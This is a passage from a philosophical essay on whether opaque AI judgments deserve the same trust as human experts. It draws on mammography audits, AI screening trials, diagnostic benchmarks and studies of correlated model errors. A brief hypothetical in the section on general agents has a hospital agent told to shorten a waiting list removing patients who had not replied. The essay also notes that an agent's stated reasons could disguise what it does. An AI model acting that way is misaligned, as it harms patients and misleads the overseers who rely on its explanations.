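Most chess federations use a version of the Elo system, which predicts a player's score from the difference between the two players' ratings:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − player's rating) ÷ 400))

A win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. A chess master rated 2400 who plays someone rated 2200 has an expected score of 0.76. After the game, the master's rating changes by the actual score minus the expected score, multiplied by a fixed number, often 10 at this level. With a multiplier of 10, a win adds 2.4 points and a loss subtracts 7.6.

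A chess master's rating depends on game results, not on the master's explanations or reputation. A chess program can earn a rating in the same way, so premise 2 fits chess very well. But few professions produce a clear result every few hours.

### How breast screening checks its readers

Breast screening tracks individual doctors' results more closely than most of medicine does. In the United States, the Mammography Quality Standards Act of 1992 and its regulations require clinics to follow up every positive mammogram, compare the radiologist's report with any biopsy result, and review each radiologist's results at least once a year. Radiologists must also read at least 960 mammograms every two years, but the rules set no minimum accuracy.

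The audit is much better at revealing false alarms than missed cancers. Suppose two radiologists each read 5,000 women's mammograms, and 30 women in each group have cancer.

| | Radiologist A | Radiologist B |
|---|---|---|
| Women called back | 450 | 300 |
| Cancers found | 27 | 18 |
| Share of women called back who have cancer | 6% | 6% |
| Cancers missed | 3 | 12 |

If a clinic follows up only the women it called back, it can fill in the first three rows. That B found fewer cancers might be a warning, or B's patients might have had fewer cancers. If the clinic learns of a missed cancer, it must review the earlier mammograms, but it does not have to search for missed cancers.

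Small numbers make an individual expert's track record harder to judge. American radiologists find about five cancers per 1,000 screening mammograms, so one who reads the legal minimum would find two or three a year. Even with perfect follow-up, estimating that person's sensitivity with any precision would take many years.

Larger studies have found big differences between radiologists. In 2002, Joann Elmore and colleagues reported that false alarm rates among 24 American radiologists ranged from 2.6% to 15.9%. Adjusting for differences between the patients and other factors narrowed the range to 3.5% to 7.9%, so some radiologists were still about twice as likely as others to give a false alarm. A 2017 study of 359 radiologists by Constance Lehman and colleagues found that most met the recommended cancer detection rate, but almost half called back more women than recommended.

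British screening readers also take a regular test called PERFORMS. Each reads the same set of difficult mammograms, for which the organisers know the answers, and then sees how their score compares with other readers'. The scheme can identify people who score far below the rest so that they can get more training. Because the set contains many more cancers than ordinary screening does, one sitting can reveal as much about missed cancers as years of routine work. But people may read differently in a test. David Gur and colleagues found in 2008 that radiologists performed better in the clinic than when they read the same mammograms in a laboratory.

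In 2023, Yan Chen and colleagues gave the same test to a commercial AI, comparing its results on 120 PERFORMS cases with those of 552 human readers. The readers' average sensitivity was 90% and their average specificity 76%. When the researchers set the AI's threshold to match those averages, its sensitivity was 91% and its specificity 77%. This is very close to the hypothetical comparison in the parity argument, although 120 cases are too few to prove that the AI and the readers are equally good.

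### Diagnoses that nobody scores

Most doctors have no such track record. An emergency doctor who sends a patient home with indigestion may never learn that the patient had a heart attack two days later and went to another hospital. In 2015, a committee of the US National Academies concluded that few healthcare organisations had a system for identifying diagnostic errors.

Radiologists outside screening often check each other's work. In the American RADPEER scheme, a radiologist reading a new scan also rates the report on the patient's previous scan. This can catch obvious mistakes, but it measures agreement between colleagues, who may both have missed the same tumour.

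Doctors' confidence can't replace a record of how often they are right. In 2013, Ashley Meyer and colleagues gave 118 doctors two easy and two difficult cases. The doctors' accuracy was 55.3% on the easy cases and 5.8% on the difficult ones, but their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4 out of 10. Without feedback, a doctor who is often wrong about difficult cases might have little reason to suspect it.

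### When experience is worth trusting

If an expert has no scored record, one can still ask whether the expert had a fair chance to become reliable. Kahneman and Klein think intuition deserves trust only if the environment is regular enough to contain cues linked to what happens next, and the expert has had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn them. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus among researchers since the 1990s on the broader point that expertise develops only under certain conditions.

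As a young man in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Feedback from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless, but he remained just as confident.

Feedback can also be misleading. Kahneman and Klein describe an early 20th-century doctor who often had a hunch that a patient was about to develop typhoid. The doctor checked by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, which gave them the disease and would have made his record of predictions look excellent.

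Kahneman and Klein consider medicine a fairly regular environment overall, but they stress that professionals are often skilled at some tasks and not at others. They cite a review by James Shanteau that lists chess masters among the professionals with good evidence of expertise and psychiatrists among those who perform poorly. Doctors and nurses appear on both lists. Kahneman and Klein do not discuss radiologists, but their conditions are easy to apply to radiology.

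| Judgment | Are there reliable cues? | Does the expert soon find out? |
|---|---|---|
| Chess master chooses a move | Yes, and the rules never change | Yes, in the game or in later analysis |
| Radiologist calls a woman back | Usually | Yes, if someone passes on the biopsy result |
| Radiologist clears a woman | Usually | Often years later, or never |
| Psychiatrist judges whether a sedative will calm a patient | Usually | Yes, often within the hour |
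| Psychiatrist predicts a suicide attempt | Only weak ones | Rarely, and the treatment may have prevented the attempt |

A radiologist may therefore have better grounds for confidence in a warning than in an all-clear, even though both come from the same training. The table also shows why a single verdict on psychiatrists would be too crude.

A model needs different conditions. It can learn from millions of labelled cases without waiting for each patient's outcome, so slow feedback matters less. But Kahneman and Klein say that a useful algorithm requires a reliable, measurable outcome, a body of similar cases, and little chance that changing conditions will make it obsolete. Like the typhoid doctor who deceived himself, a model can also learn something false from misleading data, as one did from the records of asthma patients in the pneumonia case.

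### Experts against simple formulas

In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared how well clinicians, mostly psychologists, and simple formulas predicted outcomes such as academic success or violence. The formulas used only part of the information the clinicians had, but they were more accurate in almost every study.

William Grove and colleagues published a much larger review in 2000, covering 136 studies, mainly from psychology and medicine.

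| Result | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Formula clearly better | 63 | 46% |
| No clear difference | 65 | 48% |
| Clinician clearly better | 8 | 6% |

On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate. The mean effect size was 0.12 on a common scale for different measures of accuracy, and the reviewers treated differences above 0.1 as substantial. The advantage is modest, but it matters because a formula is cheap to use and gives the same answer every time. Kahneman and Klein list suicide attempts, throat infections and the length of psychiatric hospital stays among the predictions where formulas had an especially large advantage.

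Experts do worse than formulas partly because they are inconsistent. Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to classify patients as psychotic or neurotic from the results of a personality test. He fitted a formula to each clinician's judgments, a method called policy capturing. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were based on. A formula applies the clinician's own rule the same way every time, while a tired or distracted clinician may judge the same case differently on another day. Radiologists' first impressions vary in this way too.

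Critics have long complained that many of these comparisons were unfair to clinicians. Robert Holt argued that researchers often asked clinicians to predict outcomes they had no experience of predicting. Drew Westen and Joel Weinberger argued in 2004 that the studies show a weakness in how clinicians combine information, not in what they observe. Clinicians' observations can be very useful when a formula combines them. Kahneman and Klein add that the tasks in the Grove review were generally complex and unpredictable, and that the formulas were often wrong too.

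The main finding survives these criticisms and undermines the assumption that untested experts are reliable. The finding supports testing experts and replacing them where something better exists. But it gives no reason to prefer an opaque replacement to a readable one, because most of the formulas that outperformed experts were simple enough that anyone could have checked how they reached a prediction.

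### A randomised trial of AI in breast screening

The evidence for some medical AI is now better than the evidence for most of the doctors who work with it. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard or AI-supported screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. In AI-supported screening, an AI system determined whether one or two radiologists should read it and helped them detect suspicious areas.

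The main measure was the number of *interval cancers*, which are found after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of the final round.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The investigators had decided in advance to accept AI-supported screening if they could rule out an increase of more than 20% in interval cancers. They found 12% fewer interval cancers with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. They could therefore conclude that screening with AI was not unacceptably worse by this measure, but not that it prevented interval cancers. The other main results, reported in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*, were 44% less reading work for radiologists and 29% more cancers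 detected.

The higher sensitivity may partly reflect the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm. The published rates imply that screening with AI found roughly 340 cancers, compared with 260 without it, but there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Because random assignment had made the two groups similar, most of the extra cancers probably would not otherwise have been found during the follow-up. Finding them early may have saved some women from a more dangerous cancer, but others may have been treated unnecessarily, and the trial can't yet show how many.

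The trial's main limit as evidence for the parity argument is that a radiologist still read every mammogram. Its results are a track record for radiologists working with an AI. They do not show how well the AI would do alone, or whether women should trust its score when a radiologist disagrees.

### Microsoft's diagnostic system

In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that works through a medical case step by step. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) describes a simulated panel of experts that decides what to ask the patient, which tests to order and when to revise its ideas.

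An earlier version of the study, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* by Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), describes the test. The researchers took 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Doctors and AI systems saw only two or three sentences about each patient and had to request everything else from a language model that had the full file. If they ordered a test that the original doctors had not carried out, this model made up a plausible result. Another language model compared the final diagnosis with the published one.

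In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had been drinking hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3 model, working without the panel, fixed on an antibiotic as the cause, ordered $3,431 worth of care and got the diagnosis wrong. With the panel, it considered poisons available in a hospital, asked about hand sanitiser and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports these results from the *Science* study:

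| | Difficult journal cases | More typical emergency cases |
|---|---|---|
| MAI-DxO | 83% | 80% |
| Doctors | 36% with textbooks and online references, 22% without | 47% |

The gap is very large, but the journal cases come from a teaching series that favours unusual and confusing cases. None of the patients was healthy, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often the system would diagnose a disease that was not there. The 21 doctors in the earlier version were generalists working alone, who in practice could have referred such patients to a specialist. Nobody used the answers to treat a patient. Microsoft plans a study with real patients at a Boston hospital.

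Access to references raised the doctors' accuracy on the journal cases from 22% to 36%, so even an expert's record depends heavily on the conditions of the test. In the earlier version, where they had no references, the doctors averaged 20%, but the best scored 41%. A patient choosing between these doctors would normally have no way of knowing about this difference.

The evidence from real emergency patients is more modest. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o1 model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for doctors. The study had 76 patients, so the difference was about nine patients.

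### Asking more of experts

If models must be tested for accuracy in trials, parity might require the same of experts. London's call for careful validation could apply to clinicians' judgment as well as to software, much like the audits Zerilli and colleagues propose for both.

Research on discrimination gives another reason to check people more closely. In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018), Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein argue that discrimination by people is hard to prove because their motives are hidden, sometimes from themselves. A manager who rejects a woman for a job can say that another candidate seemed a better fit. Zerilli and colleagues give a similar example from lending, quoting a researcher who says that a well-dressed young person has a better chance of getting a loan from a human credit checker than "an unshaven, dishevelled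 bloke".

With an algorithm, investigators can examine the training data, the outcome its makers chose to predict and the facts they let it use. They can also rerun it with one fact changed, such as the applicant's sex. Kleinberg and colleagues stress that this works only if the law requires companies to keep these records and open them to investigators. An algorithm trained on a biased manager's past decisions may repeat the bias, but investigators can detect it more easily in the algorithm than in the manager.

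Such methods can also expose poor human judgment. Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and two colleagues studied New York judges' decisions about whether to release defendants before trial. The judges released almost half of the 1% of defendants whom an algorithm rated most likely to miss their court date, and more than half of those released did miss it. The researchers estimated that following the algorithm could have cut missed court dates by up to 25% without jailing more people.

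The study also shows why experts are difficult to score. Nobody knows whether a jailed defendant would have come to court if released, just as nobody can do a biopsy on every woman whose mammogram looks clear. The study estimated what jailed defendants would have done by comparing strict judges with lenient ones who had similar cases. A hospital that tried to score every diagnosis would face the same difficulty, and doctors who knew it was counting their errors might avoid the sickest patients or order unnecessary tests. It would be more practical to start with fields such as screening, where outcomes are clear and readers can all take the same test.

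### What a licence shows

A defender of current practice can reply that a licence is indirect evidence of a good record. Medical students and junior doctors make thousands of judgments under supervision, and those who do badly may fail. So patients who trust a licensed doctor are relying on a record that others have checked, even if they never see it themselves.

Exams seem to measure something that matters to patients. In 2014, John Norcini and colleagues found that patients of doctors with higher scores on an American licensing exam were less likely to die in hospital. Bradley Gray and colleagues reported in 2024 that patients of newly trained hospital doctors in the top quarter on a certification exam were 8% less likely to die within a week of admission than patients of those in the bottom quarter. Supervisors' ratings of the same doctors did not predict deaths. This suggests that some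 credentials are much better evidence than others, and that colleagues' opinions may be among the weaker ones.

A licence is also weak evidence of how good a doctor is at a particular task, or still is 20 years later. In a 2005 review by Niteesh Choudhry and colleagues, about half of 62 evaluations found that doctors with more years in practice did worse on every measure of quality, and only one found that they did better on every measure. People without a medical degree can also do some of the same work just as well. Many British mammogram readers are radiographers rather than radiologists, and a study of about 1.4 million screening examinations found no meaningful difference between the two groups' performance.

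The reply therefore supports part of premise 2. Trust in a licensed expert often has some basis in past performance, but the evidence is indirect and concerns doctors in general more than the individual. A regulator's approval can provide similar evidence about a model if it is based on tests of the task the model will perform. A model's high score on a medical licensing exam would be much weaker evidence. Exam scores are informative about doctors because researchers have linked them to the doctors' later patient outcomes, but that link may not hold for a language model.

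## Whether human errors are easier to foresee

A medical exam covers only a small part of what a doctor will face. Patients assume that a doctor who passes can also handle simple things the exam didn't test, because people who can do the hard parts of a job can usually do the easy ones. Nobody can safely assume this of a language model. Hill argues against parity from such differences. He claims that what remains hidden in a model is more dangerous than what remains hidden in a person, not that models are less transparent than people.

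### Hill's three conditions

Hill thinks people can tolerate each other's opacity because the hidden processes are "stable, uniform across humans, and safe". Human brains evolved slowly and in similar environments, so people have long experience of how other people go wrong. Models change quickly, and their developers train them on very different data and give them different goals.

Hill's most extreme example comes from writers such as Nick Bostrom, who fear that an AI might carry out its instructions in a strange way, such as turning the universe into paper clips. No human would choose to do that, however badly they explained their decisions. Hill adds that an AI's plausible explanations would not be reassuring, since they could hide the processes that ought to alarm people.

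Hill's other example is discrimination. Zerilli and colleagues had argued that bias is not unique to machines, and that compulsory software updates could serve the same purpose for models as compulsory training does for professionals. Hill calls this a powerful reply to the fear that models will be racist in the ways people are. He is more worried that they will discriminate in new ways that nobody knows to look for. For example, a bank may know to check whether its loan officers react badly to an accent, but never think to check whether its model marks applicants down for the kind of phone they use.

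Hill does not think being human matters in itself. If new kinds of people appeared as quickly as new models do, with equally varied backgrounds and aims, he would not trust them with decisions either. If there were only one kind of AI, and it changed slowly and had long proved as predictable as people, there might be no relevant difference between the two. On this view, models face a stricter rule because they do worse on a test that applies to everyone. Hill therefore rejects premise 4, that no other difference matters, and his argument depends partly on facts that researchers can check.

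### A scan reader and a general agent

The paper clip example requires a system that can do many different things. Software that reads chest scans only produces a score, so whatever happens inside the network, the worst it can do is give a wrong one. A hospital therefore knows in advance that the software will sometimes miss a cancer or raise a false alarm. If the software is locked, it is also more stable than a radiologist, who gets tired and picks up new habits.

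The hospital cannot list in advance everything that might cause a wrong score. Few people would have guessed that a model might respond to a metal clip or to the mark of a particular scanner. Hill's argument is somewhat persuasive here, but it is a more direct argument for testing the software on many kinds of scan than for asking for explanations.

Radiologists are also less alike than Hill's argument suggests. Evolution gave them similar eyes and brains, but they learn to read mammograms over many years from different teachers and patients. Some raise about twice as many false alarms as others.

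The argument is much stronger against a general agent, such as a language model that reads medical records, writes to patients, orders tests and books operations. Nobody can list everything such a system might do. If a manager told it to shorten the waiting list, it might remove every patient who had not answered its last message. Hospital staff have manipulated waiting lists too, so auditors know what to look for from them, but auditors have much less experience of what an agent might do.

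Even so, limiting what an agent can do may be a better remedy than greater transparency. If an agent's stated reasons can disguise what it is doing, asking for more of them will not help. Explanations of its inner workings might help, but researchers can provide only partial ones. A hospital could, for example, let the agent draft orders but require a doctor to approve them, as it might with a new trainee.

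Hill also overstates how safe human opacity is. People have done nothing on the scale of an AI turning the universe into paper clips, but they have committed atrocities and fluently explained their reasons.

### Measuring whether two judges make the same mistakes

People often predict each other's mistakes by asking what they would find difficult themselves. A radiologist may expect a colleague to miss a faint nodule behind a rib because she could easily miss it herself. This works only if both find the same cases hard.

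*Error consistency* measures how far two judges err on the same cases, beyond what their accuracies alone would produce. The formula is

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Here, two judges agree on a case if both are right or both are wrong. If each is right 90% of the time and their errors are unrelated, both are right in 81% of cases (0.9 × 0.9) and both wrong in 1% (0.1 × 0.1), so their expected agreement is 82%. If they actually agree on 90% of cases, κ is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. The table shows what different values of κ would mean for these judges in 1,000 cases.

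| κ | Cases on which they agree | Both wrong | Only one wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 820 | 10 | 180 |
| 0.44 | 900 | 50 | 100 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 100 | 0 |

*Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) used this measure to compare people with neural networks that recognise objects. Both sorted pictures into 16 categories, such as cars, dogs and chairs. In one set, each picture combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another.

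| Who was compared on these pictures | κ |
|---|---|
| Two people, on average | 0.33 |
| A person and ResNet-50, a standard network | 0.07 |
| A person and CORnet-S, a network modelled on the brain's visual system | 0.07 |
| ResNet-50 and CORnet-S | 0.71 |

The networks' mistakes had much in common with each other's but little with people's. The more accurate networks made mistakes more like people's on silhouettes but less like people's on ordinary photographs, though only two people took the photograph test.

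Geirhos and colleagues point out that judges who make the same mistakes may still be using different methods. But if their mistakes overlap no more than they would by chance, they are probably not using the same method.

### Where newer models stand

These networks are now old, and some newer models make mistakes more like people's. *LAION-C* (2025), which tested vision models on images unlike their training images, reports κ between 0.15 and 0.45 for models and people.

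Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, gave 45 models a silhouette test that ten people had taken in an earlier study. Thirty-four models were more accurate than the people. Only four of those 34 shared people's errors as much as people shared each other's, and Claude Opus 4.6 shared the most. Other models about as accurate as these four made errors much less like people's, so a high score on the test is little help in predicting whether a model's mistakes will be familiar.

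In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 20 models and 120 people 960 two-choice questions about images and found a larger gap. When people read the question first and could look at the image for as long as they liked, the κ between one person and the majority of the others was 0.63. The highest κ between a model and the majority of people was about 0.4. The most accurate model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, got 93.5% of the questions right, compared with 81% for people.

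Some of the difference arose because people had to find small details on a screen without zooming in. The eleven strongest language-based models often correctly answered questions that most people got wrong, and three quarters of these questions came from sets with many small details. The reverse was rare. Of 518 questions that people got right, only two were missed by at least nine of those eleven models.

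None of these studies compared radiologists with software that reads scans. They suggest that a person's own sense of difficulty is a poor guide to most models' errors, but keeping a record of past errors is another way to foresee them. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) ran each of six models three times on the same 300 images, where the task was to follow paths and report a sequence of eight colours. Agreement (κ) between two runs of the same model ranged from 0.64 to 0.96. When both runs failed on an image, they gave exactly the same wrong sequence in 42% to 74% of cases, depending on the model. A mistake that seems bizarre may therefore be quite easy to predict once it has been recorded.

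### Guessing what a model will get wrong

Most users have no such record. They watch a model answer a few questions and infer what else it can do, as they would with a new colleague. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, explain how this can make a better model worse in practice. For example, one model might be able to do only arithmetic, while another can also do multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. A user who sees the second model solve the harder problems may trust it with the simpler calculus too, and get wrong answers.

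To find out how people make such inferences, the researchers asked participants how likely an AI was to answer a question correctly, then showed them how it had answered a different question and let them change their estimate. They collected 18,972 of these judgments, used them to build a program that predicts people's expectations, and checked the expectations against the answers of eight models.

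The result depended on how much mistakes mattered. If a user would rely on a model when 50% confident in it, people's expectations fitted GPT-4 best, with a score of 0.57 compared with 0.47 for Alpaca, a much smaller model. If the user required 99% confidence, GPT-4 narrowly came last, at 0.379 compared with Alpaca's 0.392. People saw a capable model succeed and became too sure that it would succeed again. In one case, Llama 2 correctly tracked football players as they swapped positions, then failed a nearly identical puzzle.

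These models are old too, and the study did not test whether people are any better at predicting other people. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) show in *Humanity's First Exam* that similar gaps remain in current models. They wrote 136 sets of four closely related questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. On a single try, the top five of 18 models got 96% to 98% of the questions right. Their chance of getting all four questions in a set right four times each averaged only 86%.

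People and models found different questions hard. People did worst on mathematics and reasoning (76% to 77%) and best on pictures (84%), while models got 98% on mathematics and 83% on pictures. Across 19 narrower types of question, the correlation between people's accuracy and models' was −0.64, so people who assumed that models struggle where they do would tend to expect errors on the wrong types of question. This pattern may be weaker for ordinary questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed.

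The questions were also harder for people than the title suggests. Individuals answered the original question in each set correctly 91% of the time, even after the researchers had removed questions that more than one person in four got wrong. One question asked about an event that never happened, and three of the four people asked named a real treaty. The researchers did not ask people the same questions repeatedly, so they cannot say whether people are more consistent than models.

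A model that failed one question in a set usually answered the other three correctly every time, so its failures are hard to foresee for someone who has watched it succeed on an almost identical question. But a tester who had seen other models fail would have a better idea of which questions it might get wrong. In one set about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question. That question had 78 wrong answers, compared with 11 for the other three combined. The types of mistake were fairly regular too. About three quarters of wrong answers came from misperceiving a picture, most often by misjudging a position or direction or by miscounting objects.

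Hill's point about stability applies to this kind of knowledge, because it goes out of date. Claude Fable 5.1 had a 50% chance of getting a whole set right every time, and its successor, Fable 5.2, had a 74% chance. A radiologist does not change that much from one month to the next. The improvement is large, but someone who had carefully learned the older model's weaknesses would have to check which remained.

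### Mistakes nobody expects of an expert

Experts also make mistakes that their colleagues would not predict. Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013), in *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, asked 24 radiologists to look for nodules in lung CT scans. The last scan contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of the average nodule, and 20 of the radiologists did not report it. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* reports that eye tracking showed 12 of those 20 had looked directly at it.

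Psychologists call this *inattentional blindness*, which means missing something obvious while concentrating on something else. The radiologists still did better than untrained volunteers, none of whom noticed the gorilla. A model trained only to find nodules might well ignore the gorilla too, and missing it would not harm a patient. But *Inattentional blindness in medicine* describes similar studies in which the unexpected object was medically important, such as a large breast mass.

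Hill could reasonably answer that this weakness is stable and widely shared, so hospitals can plan for it, for example by asking a second radiologist to look at each scan without telling them to search for nodules. But hospitals know about the weakness only because researchers tested for it. People had not discovered it through ordinary familiarity with one another, even though everyone has the same kind of attention. Colleagues who share the weakness are also less useful as a check, since a second radiologist looking for nodules would probably miss the gorilla too.

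In other respects, experts differ too much for one to be a reliable guide to another. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) collects evidence about examiners. In a British clinical exam for doctors, differences in examiners' strictness changed about one in 25 pass or fail results. In another study, 28 people graded the same computing work using a shared marking guide. Their agreement with each other was close to zero, and they were inconsistent when they regraded the same work.

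People also differ in ordinary perception. Even under the best viewing conditions, participants in Kang and colleagues' study agreed unanimously on only 45% of the questions, although each question had just two possible answers and at most nine people answered it under each condition. Human errors are more alike than Hill's critics might assume, at least compared with those of most models, but they still vary too much for a hospital to skip testing its radiologists.

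### What a pigeon lacks

Animals can do a task accurately without sharing our understanding of it. In *Pigeons (Columba livia) as Trainable Observers*, Levenson, Krupinski and colleagues (2015) rewarded pigeons with food for telling slides of cancerous breast tissue from harmless ones. The birds became very good at this and could also classify slides they had never seen. With suspicious masses in mammograms, however, they only memorised the practice images and failed on new ones.

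In *Should we replace radiologists with deep learning?*, Alvarado (2022) uses the example of pigeons to question the idea, associated with Hinton, that accurate software could replace radiologists. Alvarado concludes that the skill of birds or computers does not justify getting rid of human radiologists, according to the University of Oregon's *UO data ethicist cautions against overreliance on algorithms*.

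Suppose a pigeon and a pathologist, the doctor who reads such slides, had equally good records. The pigeon meets Hill's three conditions quite well. Pigeons evolved slowly, are much like each other, and are unlikely to endanger humanity when they can only peck one of two buttons. Most patients would presumably still prefer the pathologist. If they have a good reason, it must be something other than accuracy or Hill's conditions.

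The likely reason is that the pigeon does not know what the task is for. If someone put a slide of liver tissue under the microscope by mistake, the pathologist would stop and ask what had happened, while the pigeon would still peck a button. The pathologist also knows that one answer may lead to surgery and can take more care over a doubtful case. Eyesight is unlikely to be the reason, since Levenson and colleagues chose pigeons partly because their visual system has much in common with ours.

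This understanding adds nothing to the pathologist's score on the test slides, because the two scores in this example are equal. It helps with cases the test left out, and it helps colleagues work out which cases those might be, since they know what the pathologist is trying to do.

A hospital can get some of the same protection in other ways, such as having a technician check each slide or using software that rejects images unlike those in the test. With enough of these checks, a model that does one narrow task may not need to understand it, just as a blood test works without understanding. Such checks are much harder to design for a general agent, because no one knows all the situations it will meet. Unlike pigeons, current language models can discuss what a biopsy is for, but this does not guarantee that they will notice when something has gone wrong with a task.

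The mammogram experiment also supports testing. The pigeons that had memorised the practice images looked skilled until the researchers showed them new ones. The researchers could discover the problem this way without understanding the birds' minds.

### When one error reaches every hospital

Unfamiliar errors have an advantage, because a judge who makes different mistakes is more useful as a second opinion. Suppose 1,000 people have cancer and two scan readers each miss 20% of the cases. If their errors are independent, they will miss the same 40 people (1,000 × 0.2 × 0.2). If their errors are identical, they will miss the same 200. The table also shows how many cases both would miss if scan readers had the same error consistency as the people and networks in Geirhos and colleagues' experiment.

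| Two readers who each miss 200 of 1,000 cancers | κ | Cancers both miss |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 0 | 40 |
| A person and a network | 0.07 | 51 |
| Two people | 0.33 | 93 |
| Two different networks | 0.71 | 154 |
| Two copies of the same network | 1 | 200 |

A person paired with a network would miss 42 fewer cancers than two people would. This calculation is only an illustration, since it applies results from odd pictures of everyday objects to cancer. The hospital would also have to investigate whenever either reader was suspicious, which would produce more false alarms. Still, the radiologist Curtis Langlotz similarly says in Smithsonian magazine that radiologists will detect some findings that a machine misses. A hospital may therefore want a model whose errors differ from a radiologist's, even though the radiologist will find them harder to foresee.

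The last two rows of the table show the danger of relying on models alone. If every hospital uses the same model, a patient who seeks a second opinion at another hospital will get the same opinion. Buying from different companies may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 language models to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company had more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Two models with no publicly stated connection, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer to more than 99% of the questions that both missed.

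This weakens Ross's proposal to check an opaque model by seeing whether other models agree with it. It also matters outside medicine. Creel and Hellman (2022), whose work Kim and colleagues discuss, worry about a job applicant who is rejected everywhere because every employer uses the same algorithm. A biased manager does less damage, because the applicant can try another firm.

Kim and colleagues simulated this with real CVs and up to 20 firms, each of which interviewed the top quarter of applicants. With 20 firms choosing at random, only about 0.3% of applicants (0.75^20) would have received no interviews, but when each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none. Some of the rejected applicants were probably unsuitable, and careful human recruiters would have agreed about them too, so the simulation shows how widely rejections can overlap but not how many were mistakes.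 Kim and colleagues also cite theoretical work suggesting that a shared algorithm can benefit applicants on average, because those who get offers have more jobs to choose from.

Zerilli and colleagues do not think scale justifies a special standard for machines. They note that some people's decisions also affect millions, such as those of a national supreme court or an official who can send an army to war. They argue that an algorithm's greater impact would only raise the stakes, and that any decision-maker, human or machine, should meet a demanding standard when the stakes are that high.

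This reply preserves the principle of equal treatment, but models and radiologists would still be treated differently in practice. A model that reads scans for 500 hospitals has far more influence than any one radiologist, so by Zerilli and colleagues' own rule it should meet a stricter standard than the radiologists it works beside. A person with the same reach would have to meet that standard too.

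Using one model everywhere can also make second opinions less useful, but the reply considers only that scale makes each decision more important. If they read the same number of scans, five hundred radiologists who each miss 20% of cancers miss as many in total as one model that misses 20% everywhere. But some of the radiologists would have caught what others missed, so a patient can benefit from asking for another opinion. A health service could preserve this benefit without requiring models to be explainable, by requiring hospitals to keep a human reader or to use models that have been shown to make different mistakes.

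Repetition makes errors easier to find. Suppose a rare tumour appears twice a year in each of 500 hospitals. If a few radiologists miss it, each of their hospitals may treat the mistake as bad luck and learn nothing from it. If all 500 hospitals use one model that always misses it, they will make 1,000 identical mistakes in a year, and hospitals that pool their results should notice the pattern long before the year ends. The maker can then correct the model everywhere with one update, which nobody can do for 500 radiologists. An update could also introduce a new error in all 500 hospitals, so they would need to test each version before using it.

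## Who answers for a judgment, and what giving reasons commits them to

A model's maker can change its future judgments with an update. The philosopher Uwe Peters thinks people can change their own future judgments just by giving a reason for an earlier one. In 2022 he replied to Buckner and to Zerilli and colleagues, who had used evidence of confabulation to argue that people are about as opaque as machines. Peters argued that a person's reason can become a good guide to what they will do next, even if it was false when they gave it.

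### How a false reason can become true

Suppose a recruiter rejects an applicant because of his age but sincerely says that the applicant lacked experience. Colleagues will expect the recruiter to hold a lack of experience against other applicants, and may object if the next person hired has even less. To avoid looking inconsistent, the recruiter starts to pay attention to experience. The reason he gave, though false of the first decision, gradually becomes true of later ones. Philosophers call this *mindshaping*, because describing one's own mind also helps to shape it.

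Peters contrasts this with programs such as LIME, which explain another model's outputs but cannot change them. If LIME identifies the wrong factor, the explanation stays wrong until a programmer notices. Designers have good reason to keep the two programs separate, because a model that had to follow a simple explanation would lose the complexity that makes it accurate.

People may face a similar tradeoff. If a radiologist's feel for images is more accurate than any reason they can give, sticking to a stated reason would make them easier to predict but worse at finding cancer. Sticking to a stated reason could also improve a person's judgment, as when a doctor who wrongly claims to have followed a guideline starts following it.

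Mindshaping happens too late to help the first applicant, who wants to know why the recruiter rejected him. If he gains experience and applies again, his age may still count against him.

### When people adopt a switched choice

Peters's experimental evidence comes from follow-ups to the choice-blindness experiment, in which people explained choices they had not made. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013) asked 40 people to choose one face from each of a series of pairs, secretly switched some of their choices and had them explain the resulting choices. Later in the session, they chose from the same pairs again.

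| What happened the first time | Chose their original face again |
|---|---|
| No switch | 93.3% |
| A switch the person noticed | 82.5% |
| A switch the person did not notice | 43.8% |

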